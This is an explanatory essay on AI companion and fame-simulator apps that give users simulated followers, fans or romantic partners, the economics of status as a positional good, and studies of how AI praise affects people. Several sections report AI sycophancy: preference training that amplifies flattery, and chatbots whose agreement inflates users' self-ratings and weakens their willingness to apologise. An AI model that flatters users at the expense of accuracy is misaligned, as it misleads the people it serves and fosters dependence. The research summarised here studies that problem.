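# Should AI companions supply simulated status that users could never attain in reality?

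## What is simulated status, and which products offer it?

Simulated status is the appearance of social standing that an AI system produces for its user. For example, an app may give its user a million followers, a crowd cheering a livestream or a devoted girlfriend, none of them human. Such products spread after 2022, when large language models (programs that learn from huge amounts of text how to continue a piece of writing plausibly) became good enough to hold an open-ended conversation in character. Some are AI companions, meaning AI systems that people use for a continuing social or romantic relationship, including general chatbots not sold for that purpose. Others look more like games or social networks.

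### Status, esteem and the imitation

A person's status is how highly others regard them compared with other people. It consists of accumulated esteem, which is favourable judgement from someone who could have judged differently. A friend's praise for a song counts as esteem because the friend could have called it flat or said nothing. Esteem gives a person high status only if other people get less of it, so most people who want high status will not get it.

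Simulated status consists of signs of admiration, romantic desire or fame that an AI system produces for a user, without the human judgements they normally express. For example, an amateur singer of modest talent might want to be famous, though her recordings get only a few dozen plays each. Real fame would require many thousands of strangers to choose her songs over everything else they could be hearing, and realistically they won't. An app could instead give her a million AI fans who adore everything she sings. She would see what a famous singer sees, including climbing numbers, gushing comments and pleas for a reply, but none of it would come from a person who had heard a song and liked it. This definition leaves open whether a language model could itself judge a song.

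The signs of status differ by kind. Admiration comes from one or a few admirers who respond to something specific the user did or is. In romance, someone desires the user and chooses them, usually over rivals. Fame is attention from many strangers, most of whom the famous person will never meet. Fame is the easiest of the three to fake because so much of it reaches the famous person as a number on a screen. Convincing admiration requires an admirer who can refer to specifics, such as a song the user wrote, and convincing romance requires a partner who can also remember earlier conversations.

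### How a language model becomes a fan

A language model has no fixed character of its own. Developers give it one by placing a written description, called the system prompt, before the conversation, and the model produces text that fits it. 404 Media's *Grok Exposes Underlying Prompts for Its AI Personas* reported that in 2025 the website of Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, exposed a set of these descriptions, including one for Ani, Grok's animated romantic companion. A copy in circulation, *xAI Ani System Prompt*, begins "You are Ani, you are 22, girly, cute" and gives her a small-town childhood, a dog named Dominus and a list of tastes. These include liking people with unexpected or "nerdy" passions and disliking people who try too hard to be cool. If Ani warms to a shy programmer, the model is following a preference that someone wrote in advance, quite possibly with customers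 like him in mind.

The same method can simulate a crowd, because one model can play any number of followers if the software gives it a different description each time. An audience of a million does not need a million descriptions, since the user reads only a few dozen replies and a counter can represent everyone else.

Memory works in a similar way. The model retains nothing about the user between conversations, so the software around it stores old messages, or short notes on them, and adds the relevant ones to the prompt, the text that the model processes next time. When a companion asks the singer how Thursday's open-mic night went, the software has added a stored note about Thursday to the prompt.

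A developer can make a companion flatter the user by writing in its description that the character adores them. Training can also produce flattery without anyone intending it. After a model has learned to write, developers commonly show people pairs of its replies and ask which is better. They use these choices to fit a second program, a reward model, which scores each reply so that the chance of a rater preferring reply A to reply B is 1/(1 + e^−(score of A − score of B)). Then they tune the language model to produce replies with high scores, with a penalty for departing too far from its earlier behaviour.

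Suppose two replies to the singer are equally accurate, but one flatters her, and raters prefer that one 60% of the time. The gap in scores is then ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. If the penalty has weight β, fully optimised training multiplies the odds of the flattering reply by e^(0.41/β), which is about 58 when β is 0.1, a typical value. A model that used to flatter her half the time would now do so about 98% of the time. This is an idealised case, since real training stops short of the optimum and raters reward accuracy too. But it shows how training can turn a slight preference among raters into sycophancy, an AI system's tendency to flatter or agree with the user at the expense of accuracy.

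User satisfaction here means whatever a system's makers train or tune it to raise as a sign that users got what they wanted, such as ratings, continued use or payment. Companion and game companies often look at continued use and payment. *Cutting AI costs by >95%, scaling to 500K+ DAUs*, a customer story from the AI supplier Inworld, describes how Inworld tuned AI-written posts for Status, a simulated social network. Players rated the posts inside the game, and Inworld used the ratings to make them more accurate, funny and engaging. It also ran A/B tests, which give different versions to different players and compare how they react. The developer had a lot at stake, because an early switch to cheaper models had cut engagement by 78%. The account doesn't mention praise as a target, and players complained about posts that sounded like a "Facebook mom". The case is therefore evidence that simulated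 fans are tuned for users' approval, but only indirect evidence of flattery.

### Fame by app

Fame simulators are older than current language models. University of Waterloo's *CS alumnus Ulkar Akhundzada gives you 15 minutes of virtual fame* (2020) profiled the developer of Hype Simulator, an app that copied the look of TikTok and flooded the phone with fake notifications. It reset itself after 15 minutes, a reference to Andy Warhol's remark about fame, and topped app charts in several countries. Its bots followed a script, a limit that language models have since removed. In Inverse's *This app will get you millions of Instagram and TikTok followers*, a 19-year-old said the comments were the same ten messages from different accounts.

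Status, from the small American company WishRoll, is the largest of the newer products for which figures are available. The player picks a persona and a first follower, and the software creates a Twitter-like feed of characters from a favourite book or film, anonymous gossips, and fictional news accounts that report on the player. Each post brings replies and likes and may bring followers, along with "humour" and "aura" points that raise the player's level. Fai Nur, WishRoll's chief executive, says in AI Gamechangers' *That's the beauty of the LLM* that players can pass a billion followers and become "the most famous person in the whole universe". Each player has a separate universe, so they can all become the most famous person in their own. Nur says the biggest reason people use Status is to experience fame and a different life, ahead of entering an existing story.

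Players can also fail. WishRoll invites people to "become famous, or...get cancelled" in its App Store listing for *status*. An energy bar limits how much a player can do in a day. Players who run out can wait until the next day, refer a friend or buy extra actions, which range from $1.49 for ten a day to $6.99 for fifty.

Status left its test phase in February 2025. PocketGamer.biz's *How Status created a million-user AI social simulation in a month* reported that by March it had a million registered users and 500,000 daily users, who spent an average of 1 hour and 36 minutes a day in the app. Most were girls aged 13 to 18. These numbers come from the company, and later figures are hard to reconcile. In March 2026, the startup investor Y Combinator (2026), which backed WishRoll, listed "over 3 million users worldwide" without saying how many were still active. A June 2026 press release from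 Inworld gave more than 500,000 daily users and over 90 minutes a day, probably repeating the old figures. An outside estimate on AppGoblin's *status* page, from around May 2026, put installs at 9.6 million and monthly users at about 890,000. If both that monthly estimate and the daily figure were right, more than half of monthly users would open the app on an average day, a high share for a mobile game. Millions of people have probably tried Status, but its current daily audience is uncertain.

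SocialAI, which the developer Michael Sayman released in 2024, has no story or levels. Users post as themselves, and bots reply. Every user starts with a million followers, as Utterback found on signing up (*I tried the "social media" app where everyone has 1 million followers*). Users also choose what kinds of followers they have. Xataka On's *This Is SocialAI, the Social Media Platform Where You're the Only Human* counted 32 types, including fans, trolls and intellectuals.

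Sayman told Utterback that the app exists to challenge people's ideas, not validate them, and some of the bots are rude. "Negative Ned" called Utterback's first post "more noise in a sea of mediocrity". Yet the reviewer in PC Gamer's *I've tried the new deliberately anti-social AI-only social media app* concluded that even the critics were yes-men. That conclusion is understandable, because Ned is negative about everything when the user has asked for a pessimist, and its criticism carries no more information about the post than a fan's praise does. Landymore's *Bizarre New AI App Simulates If You Were Famous* describes a test by The Verge, whose tester posted the meaningless filler text "Lorem ipsum" and got replies about how art brings people together. SocialAI appears to have stayed small, with 353 ratings on its store listing, compared with 144,000 for Status.

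*Parallel Live*, an app from Big Brains, imitates a livestream. The phone shows the user's camera feed under scrolling comments and hearts, and AI viewers respond to what the user says aloud. In the app's listing, Big Brains calls it the "#1 Fame simulator" and also recommends it for practicing public speaking. Larger audiences, of up to 100,000 viewers, and gifts from fans cost extra. A year's access sells for about $100. One happy App Store reviewer reports telling the bots about being related to President Taft and getting requests to hear much more.

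These apps differ in whom the simulated fans admire. In Status, they usually admire a character, such as an idealised self or a Jedi, and the player is slightly removed from the praise, as an actor is. In SocialAI and Parallel Live, they admire the user directly. The singer could play a pop star in Status, while fans in the other two apps could tell her that her own voice is wonderful.

### Romance with a score

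Ani, which xAI released in July 2025, is an animated anime character with an expressive voice. Tom's Guide's *I tried Grok's new companion feature* describes her as "designed to flirt with you". CyberLink's *Complete Guide to Ani*, a software vendor's set of tips for users, says that some kinds of conversation raise an affection score and others lower it. The guide gives a range of −10 to +15, though this may be how much a single message can change the score rather than the limits of the score itself. Ani acts like a devoted girlfriend, can become jealous, and responds to rudeness with coldness or swearing.

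A partner who could not refuse would hardly seem to have chosen the user, so the designers built in a coldness that resembles refusal. But the scoring rule behind it is the same for everybody and does not depend on whether such a partner would be out of the user's league in real life. A user can look up which remarks earn points and then make them.

Ani is part of Grok, a general chatbot with a broad audience. Common Sense Media (2026), an American non-profit that reviews media for families, tested the Grok app with accounts posing as teenagers and judged its overall risk "Unacceptable". It noted that Apple's store rated the app for ages 13 and up.

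### Who knows, and how much of a life it fills

All the products above offer disclosed simulation, meaning that a user who reads the description can learn that the admirers are artificial. SocialAI has the plainest notice, stating in its listing that it "does not have real users" and that all followers are fictional characters. But young users may not understand such a notice, and Parallel Live is rated 4+ and Status 9+. Realistic design can also weaken a notice's effect. Nur says that Status has to feel realistic "or else it's kind of lame", and its private messages include read receipts and characters who leave the chat and return.

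Undisclosed simulation can deceive either the user or a bystander. PC Gamer's reviewer complains that bots seeking followers crowd the replies to popular posts on X, and someone whose post draws fifty such replies may think they came from fifty people. In other cases, the user knows the audience is fake but a bystander does not. 404 Media's *Men Use Fake Livestream Apps With AI Audiences to Hit on Women* describes promotional videos for Parallel Live in which men in bars and clubs show women a screen with 20,000 viewers. In one, a woman asks the man whether he is rich and then leaves with him. The scenes may be staged, but they present the fake audience to customers as a way to win real attention from people who believe in it. Several governments now require some kind of notice to users, but this does not protect bystanders.

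The share of a person's esteem that comes from the simulation also matters. Fifteen minutes of Hype Simulator is play. An hour and a half a day is a larger commitment, but hours alone don't show what the app has replaced. WishRoll's Discord community had almost 200,000 members in 2025, who swapped screenshots of their adventures. A teenager might therefore get simulated fame in the game and real esteem from other players for being funny about it. The update notes for Status now mention a multiplayer mode too. But Nur reports hearing from many users that they prefer the app to real social media.

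The singer might open the app on a dull evening, enjoy the cheering, and still go to the open-mic night on Thursday with the same few friends. Or she might stop going, because her fans in the app are kinder and there are a million of them. In that case the app has become her main source of esteem, even if she spends no more time on it than before.

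## Why can't everyone have high status in reality?

Real status is scarce because it depends on comparison. If every singer at an open-mic night improves by the same amount, the show gets better but nobody's ranking changes. An economy can make enough food and phones for most people, but it can't make more first places. Economists call status a positional good, and they explain that much of the effort people put into gaining it cancels out because others are making the same effort.

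### Positional goods

The economist Fred Hirsch coined the term in *Social Limits to Growth* (1976), where he tried to explain why economic growth had been so disappointing in rich countries. Once people have enough food, clothing and shelter, he argued, they turn to things that growth can't make more of, such as leadership jobs, unspoiled land and status symbols. In the chapter *The Neglected Realm of Social Scarcity*, he concluded that no amount of growth can satisfy the desire for social distinction.

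Hirsch never clearly defined positional goods, but *What is a positional good?* (Tyssedal, 2025) reconstructs his concept as scarce goods whose supply can't be increased much, if at all, without lowering their quality. The limit may be physical, as with Rembrandt's paintings, or social, as with status symbols. People value a status symbol because few others own it, so making more copies removes what buyers were paying for. When too many people want a positional good, Hirsch expected crowding, rising prices or a longer "obstacle course". For example, as more applicants get degrees, employers ask for more education for the same jobs. Similarly, when everyone an amateur singer knows buys a good microphone, a clean recording no longer makes her stand out.

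Robert Frank, who developed the idea in *Choosing the Right Pond* (1985), instead defines a positional good as one whose value depends heavily on how it compares with others of its kind. By this definition an interview suit is positional, even though tailors can make any number of suits. Access to a beach is positional only in Hirsch's sense, since a swimmer needn't compare it with anything. Tyssedal points out that both definitions apply to the top places in any ranking, because the number of those places is, in Frank's words, "fixed inescapably by the laws of simple arithmetic". High status is therefore positional in both senses.

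Pagano's *Positional Goods and Asymmetric Development* gives the narrowest definition, under which a good is positional only if one person's positive consumption of it requires someone else's negative consumption. This excludes beaches and paintings, because people could in principle share them equally. Robinson Crusoe, alone on his island, can have as much food as he can gather but no prestige. He can have prestige only once Friday arrives, and only at Friday's expense.

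In Pagano's formula for this, when one person consumes an amount x of a good, everyone else consumes t times x. For a sandwich, t is 0, since nobody else gets any. For a pure public good, such as clean air, t is 1. For a pure positional good, t is −1, as when one football team's three-point lead is its rival's three-point deficit. People will therefore put too much into positional goods, because those they push down have no market in which to bargain with them. Suppose the singer would pay 100 to move up five places, and each of the five people she passes would pay 15 to stop her. The move is worth only 25 to the six of them together, but she has reason to spend up to 100 on it.

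If N people are ranked without ties, their ranks run from 1 to N and add up to N(N+1)/2. Among ten singers, the total is 55 and the average is 5.5, however well they sing. If one climbs from eighth to third, she gains five places and five others lose one each. Ties don't change the total, because two singers who share first place take up places one and two and count as 1.5 each. Happiness and esteem, however, have no fixed total. The singer may care a great deal about her climb while the people she passes barely notice, and an audience can think better of all ten.

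### What the competition costs

A standard economic model shows how badly effort can cancel out. The numbers here are an illustration, not an estimate.

Ten equally gifted singers compete for a recording contract worth 100 to whoever gets it. Each wins with a probability equal to her share of the total effort. If one of them spends x and the other nine spend Y between them, she can expect

100 · x/(x + Y) − x.

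She will keep adding effort until one more unit raises her expected winnings by only one unit, which happens when 100 · Y/(x + Y)² = 1. Since all ten are alike, Y is 9x, and the equation gives x = 9. In general, n rivals for a prize worth V each put in V(n−1)/n² units of effort. Here the ten put in 90 in total for a prize worth 100. Each has a one-in-ten chance of winning, worth 10, and puts in 9, so her expected gain is 1, or V/n² in general.

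They would all do better if each limited her effort to 1, since the odds would be the same and each could expect to gain 9. But then any one of them could raise her effort to 21, win 70% of the time and expect to gain 49. All ten have this incentive, so the restraint is unlikely to last unless someone can enforce it.

The model also implies that people with slightly less talent may do best not to compete. Suppose that nine of the singers are equally good and the tenth gets less out of each hour of practice. The nine will spend about 89 hours between them. The tenth should enter only if an hour of her practice is more than about 89% as effective as an hour of theirs. Below that level, the added chance of winning isn't worth the effort of practicing.

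Real contests are usually less wasteful than the model suggests, because it treats all effort as waste. Singers often enjoy practising, and listeners get songs out of it. Money that people spend purely on looking successful brings fewer such benefits. The competition can also be expensive for people who never wanted to join it. *Are Positional Externalities Different?* uses market evidence to argue that many people who fall behind suffer hurt feelings and also large economic costs that they can't easily avoid. A job applicant with no interest in clothes may still have to buy a more expensive suit because the other applicants have.

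### Do people care about rank?

This matters because many people care how much they have compared with others. In 1998 Sara Solnick and David Hemenway published a survey that tested this with a series of choices. According to Harvard Magazine, the respondents were 257 staff, faculty and students at Harvard's School of Public Health. One of the choices was between earning $50,000 when others earn $25,000 and earning $100,000 when others earn $200,000, and 48% chose the smaller income and the higher rank.

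The answers depended on which good people were asked about. Overcoming Bias' *Mea Culpa*, which quotes the published results, lists attractiveness and intelligence among the goods where people cared most about having more than others, and vacation time among those where they cared least. The choices were hypothetical, and a small majority preferred the larger income. Still, if people wanted only material goods, it would be hard to explain why nearly half of them gave up $50,000 to stay ahead.

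Higher rank is also associated with greater happiness. Tan and Adler (2020) combined 357 studies with more than 2.3 million participants and found that well-being was more closely related to people's own sense of their social rank than to their income or education. But this may be because cheerful people rate their own rank higher.

Respect from people nearby may matter more than position in society at large. *The Local Ladder Effect* (Anderson, Kraus and colleagues, 2011 working paper; final version 2012) studied 80 members of 12 student groups, such as sororities. Each student's local status combined ratings from fellow members, the student's own rating and the number of leadership posts held. Students one standard deviation higher in local status were about 0.35 standard deviations higher in well-being. For family income the figure was 0.02, too small to distinguish from zero. A second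 study followed 116 business students from just before graduation to nine months after it. Those who felt more respected in their new workplace than they had among their classmates tended to become happier, and income predicted well-being less strongly. These students rated their own status, so a general change in mood could have affected both measures.

In an experiment described in the same paper, people who compared themselves with someone at the bottom of a ladder of respect reported higher well-being, by 0.57 standard deviations, than those who compared themselves with someone at the top. FORRT's *The Local-Ladder Effect*, an entry in a database of replications, reports that a much larger replication by many laboratories instead found a difference of 0.04 in the opposite direction.

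Anderson and Hildreth (2024), in *Status and subjective well-being*, used a more direct method. They told students in groups of five that their groupmates had rated their status at either 4 or 6 out of 7, and that the other members had averaged either 4 or 6. The ratings were invented. They analysed data from 226 students in the first study and 405 in the second. About half of the students in the second study first wrote about their most important values, an exercise meant to make status matter less. The table leaves out these students. A score of zero is roughly average well-being.

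| Own rating | Others' rating | Well-being, first study | Well-being, second study |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 4 | 0.33 | 0.14 |
| 6 | 6 | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| 4 | 4 | 0.00 | 0.04 |
| 4 | 6 | −0.41 | −0.42 |

When everyone had the same rating, it made no detectable difference whether that rating was 4 or 6, as one would expect if people care about relative standing. Having the only low rating hurt in both studies. Having the only high rating helped in the first study, but in the second it was not detectably better than everyone having a high rating.

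So the evidence that people hate being below others is stronger than the evidence that they enjoy being above them. This matters because members of a group can all avoid being below others by being equals, but they can't all be above the rest. An earlier study by Tyler and Blader, which Anderson and Hildreth discuss, also found that self-esteem depended mainly on being a member in good standing and very little on being in better standing than others. And students who did the values exercise in groups where everyone had a high rating were happier than students in similar groups who skipped it. But these were brief experiments on undergraduates, and a rating from four near-strangers is very different from a reputation.

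### Would more ladders help?

If local respect is what counts, people could form more groups in which to earn it. A thousand people ranked together have one first place, but split into groups of ten they have a hundred. Pagano allows for such "local" positional goods, where one person's gain lowers only a few others. But the average rank in each group is still 5.5 out of ten.

People can gain more status when they value different things. Suppose one of two friends sings better and the other cooks better. If each cares mainly about her own skill and respects the other's, both come first at what matters most to them. Societies already offer many separate ways to gain status, such as chess clubs, church choirs and gardening shows. Marginal Revolution's *Polycentric Status Contests* (2025) quotes a paper that predicts zero-sum contests will become more prominent as societies get richer, but also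 argues that some are worse than others. Gardening shows seem to be among the better ones because people who lose still have their gardens.

This remedy has limits. A champion at a game nobody else plays gets little esteem for it, and groups are also ranked against each other. The best singer in a village may mostly care what people in the city think. Status also affects who gets other scarce things. *A Generative Model of Conspicuous Consumption and Status Signaling* (Cross, Grau-Moya and colleagues, 2026) describes status as a relative ranking that governs access to attention, allies and mates. Creating a new status hierarchy doesn't increase the supply of any of these. In the paper's simulations, characters run by language models formed subcultures, and even invented goods became prestigious once the characters met and talked. This suggests that new status symbols are easy to create, but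 not that the people who adopt them end up better off.

Mutual respect depends even less on ranking some people below others. Fiorito and Vatiero contrast positional goods with relational goods, such as friendship, which people enjoy more when others enjoy them too. Some of the benefit of local status may be relational. In a survey of 315 Americans, Anderson and colleagues found that the link between respect and well-being shrank from 0.30 to 0.09 once they took into account how accepted people felt. One survey taken at a single time can't establish causation, but the result fits the idea that people want respect largely as a sign that they belong, and belonging doesn't require anyone else to rank lower.

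Status is therefore zero-sum when it means rank within a group, but respect is not. The regulars at an open-mic night can all respect one another's singing, but they can't all be the star.

### Fame and romance

Fame fits the positional model closely. The reference entry *Positional Goods* uses it as an example because if everyone were famous, no one would be. One reason is that attention is limited. If each person can keep up with 150 performers, people can have only 150 followers each on average, and at most one person in about 6,700 can have a million. Total attention can grow as populations grow and people spend more time on their phones, but far too slowly to make most people famous. Recordings increase the competition, because one singer can now reach everybody who might otherwise have listened to a local one.

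Romance fits the model less well. A couple getting together may disappoint a rival, but it doesn't push everyone else down a place. How much people compete depends on how far their tastes agree. Suppose ten people are looking for partners among ten others. If everyone ranks the candidates in the same order, only one person on each side can have the favourite, and the average partner will rank 5.5 however they pair off. If tastes differ and attraction is mutual, all ten couples could be each other's first choices. Real tastes lie somewhere in between. The survey result on attractiveness suggests that looks, at least, involve a good deal of comparison. So a partner who is right for one particular person need not be a positional good, unlike one whom everybody wants.

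### Would abundance make a difference?

In *Deep Utopia* (2024), the philosopher Nick Bostrom imagines a world where technology has solved every practical problem. Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review* gives the example of a five-hundred-storey palace, which anyone who wanted one could have by asking. Positional goods, which depend on ranking above other people, are an exception. As the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel explains in *Evolutionary Considerations Against a Plastic Utopia* (2025), Bostrom accepts that even such a world couldn't give everyone everything, since not everyone can come first in a contest. If two people each want to be the better singer, no machine can satisfy both, because their wishes contradict each other.

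Competition could therefore outlast the need to earn a living. In a review of the book, Smith notes that some people might keep working for status, since only so many can go to Oxford or Harvard. The Economist's *If AI advances mean machines can do the work* similarly predicts that people will probably still enjoy outdoing each other at art, music and sport, even if AI outdoes them all. On this view, AI could make status a larger part of what people want because so much else would be easy to get, as Hirsch thought growth did.

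The most obvious solution is to change how people feel. Bostrom's utopians could "wirehead", or produce happiness by acting directly on the brain. Everyone could then feel like a winner at once, but actual winning would be as scarce as before. According to the Astral Codex Ten review, many people would regard this as cheating, and much of Bostrom's book is a search for ways of living that would satisfy them.

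### Three meanings of "unattainable"

Status can be out of reach because not everyone can have it. This is true of fame, but it doesn't show that any particular person must go without, since some people do become famous. Other kinds of status are impossible for a particular person, whatever they do. A man of fifty, for example, can't become a child star. Status can also require giving up more than the person is willing to. A gifted singer might have a fair chance of fame if she gave up her job, her savings and most of her evenings for ten years, and might sensibly decide not to.

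Fame is scarce for everyone, but the amateur singer's main problem is that her modest talent puts it out of reach. She could make every sacrifice fame requires and still not become famous. Someone who merely found the sacrifices too great might change their mind if fame required fewer, but that would do little for her, because it would also attract more rivals with better voices.

Such judgements are forecasts and can be wrong. A lonely man who believes that no woman could ever love him may be mistaken, and the fact that not everyone can rank highly gives him no reason to believe it. Many players of the fame game Status are teenagers, and it is often too early to tell what they will be good at. Even the singer, for whom fame is out of reach, could have the respect of the regulars on Thursday nights, which isn't unattainable in any of the three senses.

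## Does praise or affection from a machine work as it does from a person?

Kind words from a machine can improve people's mood and self-esteem, even when they know no person wrote them. But people usually value the same words more if they think a person did. The evidence comes mostly from experiments that last a few minutes, which can't show the effects over weeks or months.

### A flattering computer in 1997

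Fogg and Nass (1997), in *Silicon sycophants*, had 41 people work with a computer on a shared task. One group got praise presented as sincere, another got flattery they knew had nothing to do with how well they were doing, and a third got only generic feedback. The flattery group still reported a better mood than the generic-feedback group, thought they had performed better, and liked the computer more. They responded much like the people who took the praise to be sincere.

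Fogg and Nass concluded that flattery from a computer can have the same general effects as flattery from a person. But their experiment had no human flatterer, and they relied on earlier research for that comparison. Their groups also had only about 14 people each, which is often too few to detect a difference smaller than about one standard deviation. Sincere praise may therefore have had an advantage they missed. They had stronger evidence that people can enjoy praise they know they haven't earned.

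### The same words with a different label

A reply from an AI might please people because it is well written, or disappoint them because an AI wrote it. To tell these effects apart, researchers have to vary the words and their supposed author separately.

In Yin, Jia and Wakslak's *AI can help people feel heard* (2024), participants described a complex situation they were dealing with and received a reply from either a person or an AI. Each reply was labeled, sometimes falsely, as written by one or the other. The AI's replies made people feel more heard and better understood than the human replies did, but people felt less heard when a reply was labeled as AI-written. Ovsyannikova, de Mello and Inzlicht (2025), in *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans*, point out that the two effects roughly cancelled out. When the labels were accurate, people felt equally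 heard by the AI and the human.

Rubin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy*, removed differences in wording by having an AI write every reply. In nine studies with 6,282 participants, they told some participants that a human had written the replies. Those participants found the replies more empathic and supportive, and felt better after reading them, than participants who were told an AI had written them. In the first study, the gap in perceived empathy was a modest 0.34 standard deviations. At that size, a randomly chosen person who believed the author was human would give a higher rating than a randomly chosen person from the other group about 60% of the time.

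One small replication found the same result. *Replication of Study 1a by Rubin et al.* (Zhao, 2025), a student project at Stanford, used a different language model and analysed data from 272 people. The gap was 0.47 standard deviations, though with a sample that size the true figure could easily be as low as the original one. The AI label lowered the empathy ratings, but both groups still rated the replies above 8 out of 10 on average.

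The label seems to matter most when the words express feeling. Rubin and colleagues found that replies emphasising shared emotion and care accounted for most of the gap. In Zhao's data, the label had little effect on whether people felt understood, but it did affect whether they thought the other party shared their feelings or cared about them. If the same holds for praise, the amateur singer might accept an AI's remark that her second verse is stronger than her first, but get less from its claim that the song moved it to tears. Knowing that the partner is artificial would then weaken romance more than admiration.

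In Rubin and colleagues' studies, participants who suspected, without any prompting, that their human partner had used AI found the reply less empathic. Zhao didn't detect this effect, but *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice* reports a similar pattern. In that experiment, 1,050 people were given medical advice labelled as coming from a human, an AI, or a human with AI help. They found the advice labelled as human more empathic than the advice labelled as AI, by 0.27 standard deviations. They found the advice labelled as human with AI help no more empathic than the advice labelled as AI.

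Rubin and colleagues' label experiments don't measure how much good an openly artificial reply does, because every participant got a kind reply. Measuring that requires a comparison with other ways of spending the time. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (De Freitas, 2026) describes experiments in which talking to an AI companion relieved loneliness more than watching YouTube or writing a journal did, and about as much as talking to a human stranger. The main reason seemed to be that people felt heard.

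### Which would people rather have?

People tend to choose empathy from a human over empathy from an AI, even though they rate the AI's empathy higher. Wenger, Cameron and Inzlicht (2026), in *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher*, ran four studies with 148 to 196 participants each. In three of them, participants imagined themselves in a series of situations, such as arriving to visit their father and learning that he had died. Each time, they chose whether to read a reply from a human or an AI, and then read one from the source they chose. Participants in the fourth study described events from their own lives and later received replies written for them.

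Participants had a consistent but modest preference for the human, whom they chose 57% to 62% of the time, depending on the study. Between 11% and 26% of people mostly chose the AI. Yet participants rated the AI's replies higher in every study. The gap was more than 0.8 points on a seven-point scale when student research assistants wrote the human replies. It was about 0.2 when the human replies were selected for quality, including some written by trained crisis responders, and about 0.3 when the replies concerned events from participants' own lives.

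People might value human sympathy because it takes effort, and Wenger and colleagues found that replies that seemed effortful made people feel more cared for. But participants thought the AI had put in more effort than the humans, perhaps because its replies were more polished. The AI's replies did not reliably seem more authentic than good human replies or make people feel more connected to the writer. Authenticity and connection may be part of what people want when they choose a human.

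All the humans in these studies were strangers, some of them paid per reply. A language model that writes better condolences than a stranger may still do worse than an old friend. There is also some evidence that people value human attention enough to wait for it. According to Workplace Insight's *People put a value on human connection*, participants in Rubin and colleagues' research were willing to wait days or weeks for a human's reply when a chatbot's was available immediately.

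### The comfort of not being judged

Sometimes people feel better if they think a supportive message came from a machine. Raveendhran and Foulk (2026), in *Judged by Humans, Comforted by Machines*, asked 600 people to imagine arriving late for work and played them a recording of a rude supervisor. Participants wrote about how this made them feel, then all heard the same supportive message. Half thought it came from a coworker and half from an AI system.

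People who thought the support came from an AI worried less about what the supporter thought of them than people who thought it came from a human, by 0.44 standard deviations. They were also less anxious, by 0.57 standard deviations, and less stressed, by 0.37. A second experiment with 1,099 people found smaller differences in the same direction, whether the supposed human was a coworker or a stranger on a support hotline. The researchers collected these data in 2021, before most people had used a chatbot that could converse well. But in a later experiment with real conversations, people again felt less judged by an AI, and they felt better afterwards.

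These results seem to conflict with Rubin and colleagues' finding that a human label makes people feel better, probably because the participants had different needs. Someone who has just been told off by a boss may be embarrassed, and will be glad of a listener whose opinion doesn't count. In a pilot survey, Raveendhran and Foulk found that people expected humans to be much more likely than AI to judge them harshly.

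If that is right, machines should be better at consoling people than at praising them. The singer may prefer to tell an AI about a disastrous open-mic night because she needn't fear its contempt, but the same belief would make its praise after a successful night worth less to her. Raveendhran and Foulk tested only support after a bad experience, so the prediction about praise is still a guess.

### Flattery and self-image

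Flattery can change what people think of themselves even when it isn't about them. *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 3,285 people. Most of them had a short conversation with a chatbot about a political issue such as gun control. *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are "better than average"* (Hedrih, 2026) explains that the researchers instructed some chatbots to affirm participants' views and others to challenge them. A control group chatted about cats and dogs.

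The agreeable chatbots made participants more certain of their political views. Although the conversation was about politics, the chatbots also made them more likely to rate themselves as better than average on traits such as intelligence and empathy. Being better than average is a matter of rank, so this belief can't be accurate for everyone.

Participants also thought the agreeable chatbots were unbiased and the disagreeable ones highly biased. People are unlikely to discount flattery they think is fair. The third experiment separated the facts a chatbot presented from its approval of the user. One-sided facts changed people's opinions the most, and approval did the most to make the conversation enjoyable.

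A selective source can mislead even someone who reasons perfectly and has no vanity. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) shows this mathematically for an AI that picks examples to fit what the user already believes. Suppose the singer thinks there is a 50% chance that she is talented. She also thinks that a random listener would say something nice 80% of the time if she is talented and 40% of the time if she isn't. Each nice comment should then double the odds that she is talented, and five in a row should take her from 50% to about 97%. But if an AI shows her only nice comments, she will see five in a row whether she is talented or not. Her only mistake is treating the comments the AI selected as a random sample.

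In an experiment from the same paper, people tried to work out a hidden rule behind sets of numbers. The 105 people who worked with a standard GPT model, which had no special instructions to flatter them, became 5.4 points (0.24 standard deviations) more confident over three rounds. Some of that increase may have come from practice.

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, studied how flattery affects people in conflicts. They collected 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly, all from cases where readers had decided that they had. Eleven leading AI models sided with the poster in 51% of these cases on average. They then ran three experiments in which participants received replies that either endorsed or criticised their behaviour in a conflict. The table shows how much higher or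 lower the endorsed group scored than the criticised group on seven-point scales.

| Experiment | Participants | Belief that they were in the right | Willingness to repair the relationship |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, warm or neutral tone | 804 | +2.04 | −1.45 |
| Imagined conflict, human or AI label | 801 | +1.53 | −1.03 |
| Real conflict, live chat with an AI | 800 | +1.04 | −0.49 |

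The effects were smaller in real conflicts, where participants knew the other person and had presumably partly made up their minds already, but they were still substantial for an eight-round conversation. When participants wrote to the other person, 75% of those who had received criticism apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received endorsement. Participants also rated the flattering replies as better and said they were about 13% more likely to come back for advice.

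The labelling experiment that Cheng and colleagues added after their 2025 preprint is the most relevant to simulated status. Participants trusted the reply less, and were less keen to return, when they thought an AI rather than a person had written it. Yet the flattery changed their view of the conflict by about the same amount in both cases, although an experiment of this size could miss a modest difference. This suggests that people can think less of a flatterer because it is a machine and still be swayed by it. If so, telling users that their fans are artificial may make the fans less exciting without protecting users' judgement.

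These experiments compared flattery with criticism, so it is hard to tell how much of the gap came from each. Cheng and colleagues had trouble finding a middle option because participants often took neutral replies as approval. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) includes an impartial chatbot for comparison and also looks at effects over time.

People like some kinds of flattery more than others. For *The Social Sycophancy Scale*, Rehani, Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues (2026) had 877 people read conversations between a user and a chatbot and rate the chatbot's behaviour. The ratings fell into three groups, labelled uncritical agreement, obsequiousness and excitement. Readers tended to like chatbots that seemed excited by the conversation and dislike those that seemed desperate to please. This suggests that a simulated fan should be enthusiastic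 without grovelling, though people may tolerate grovelling more when it is directed at them.

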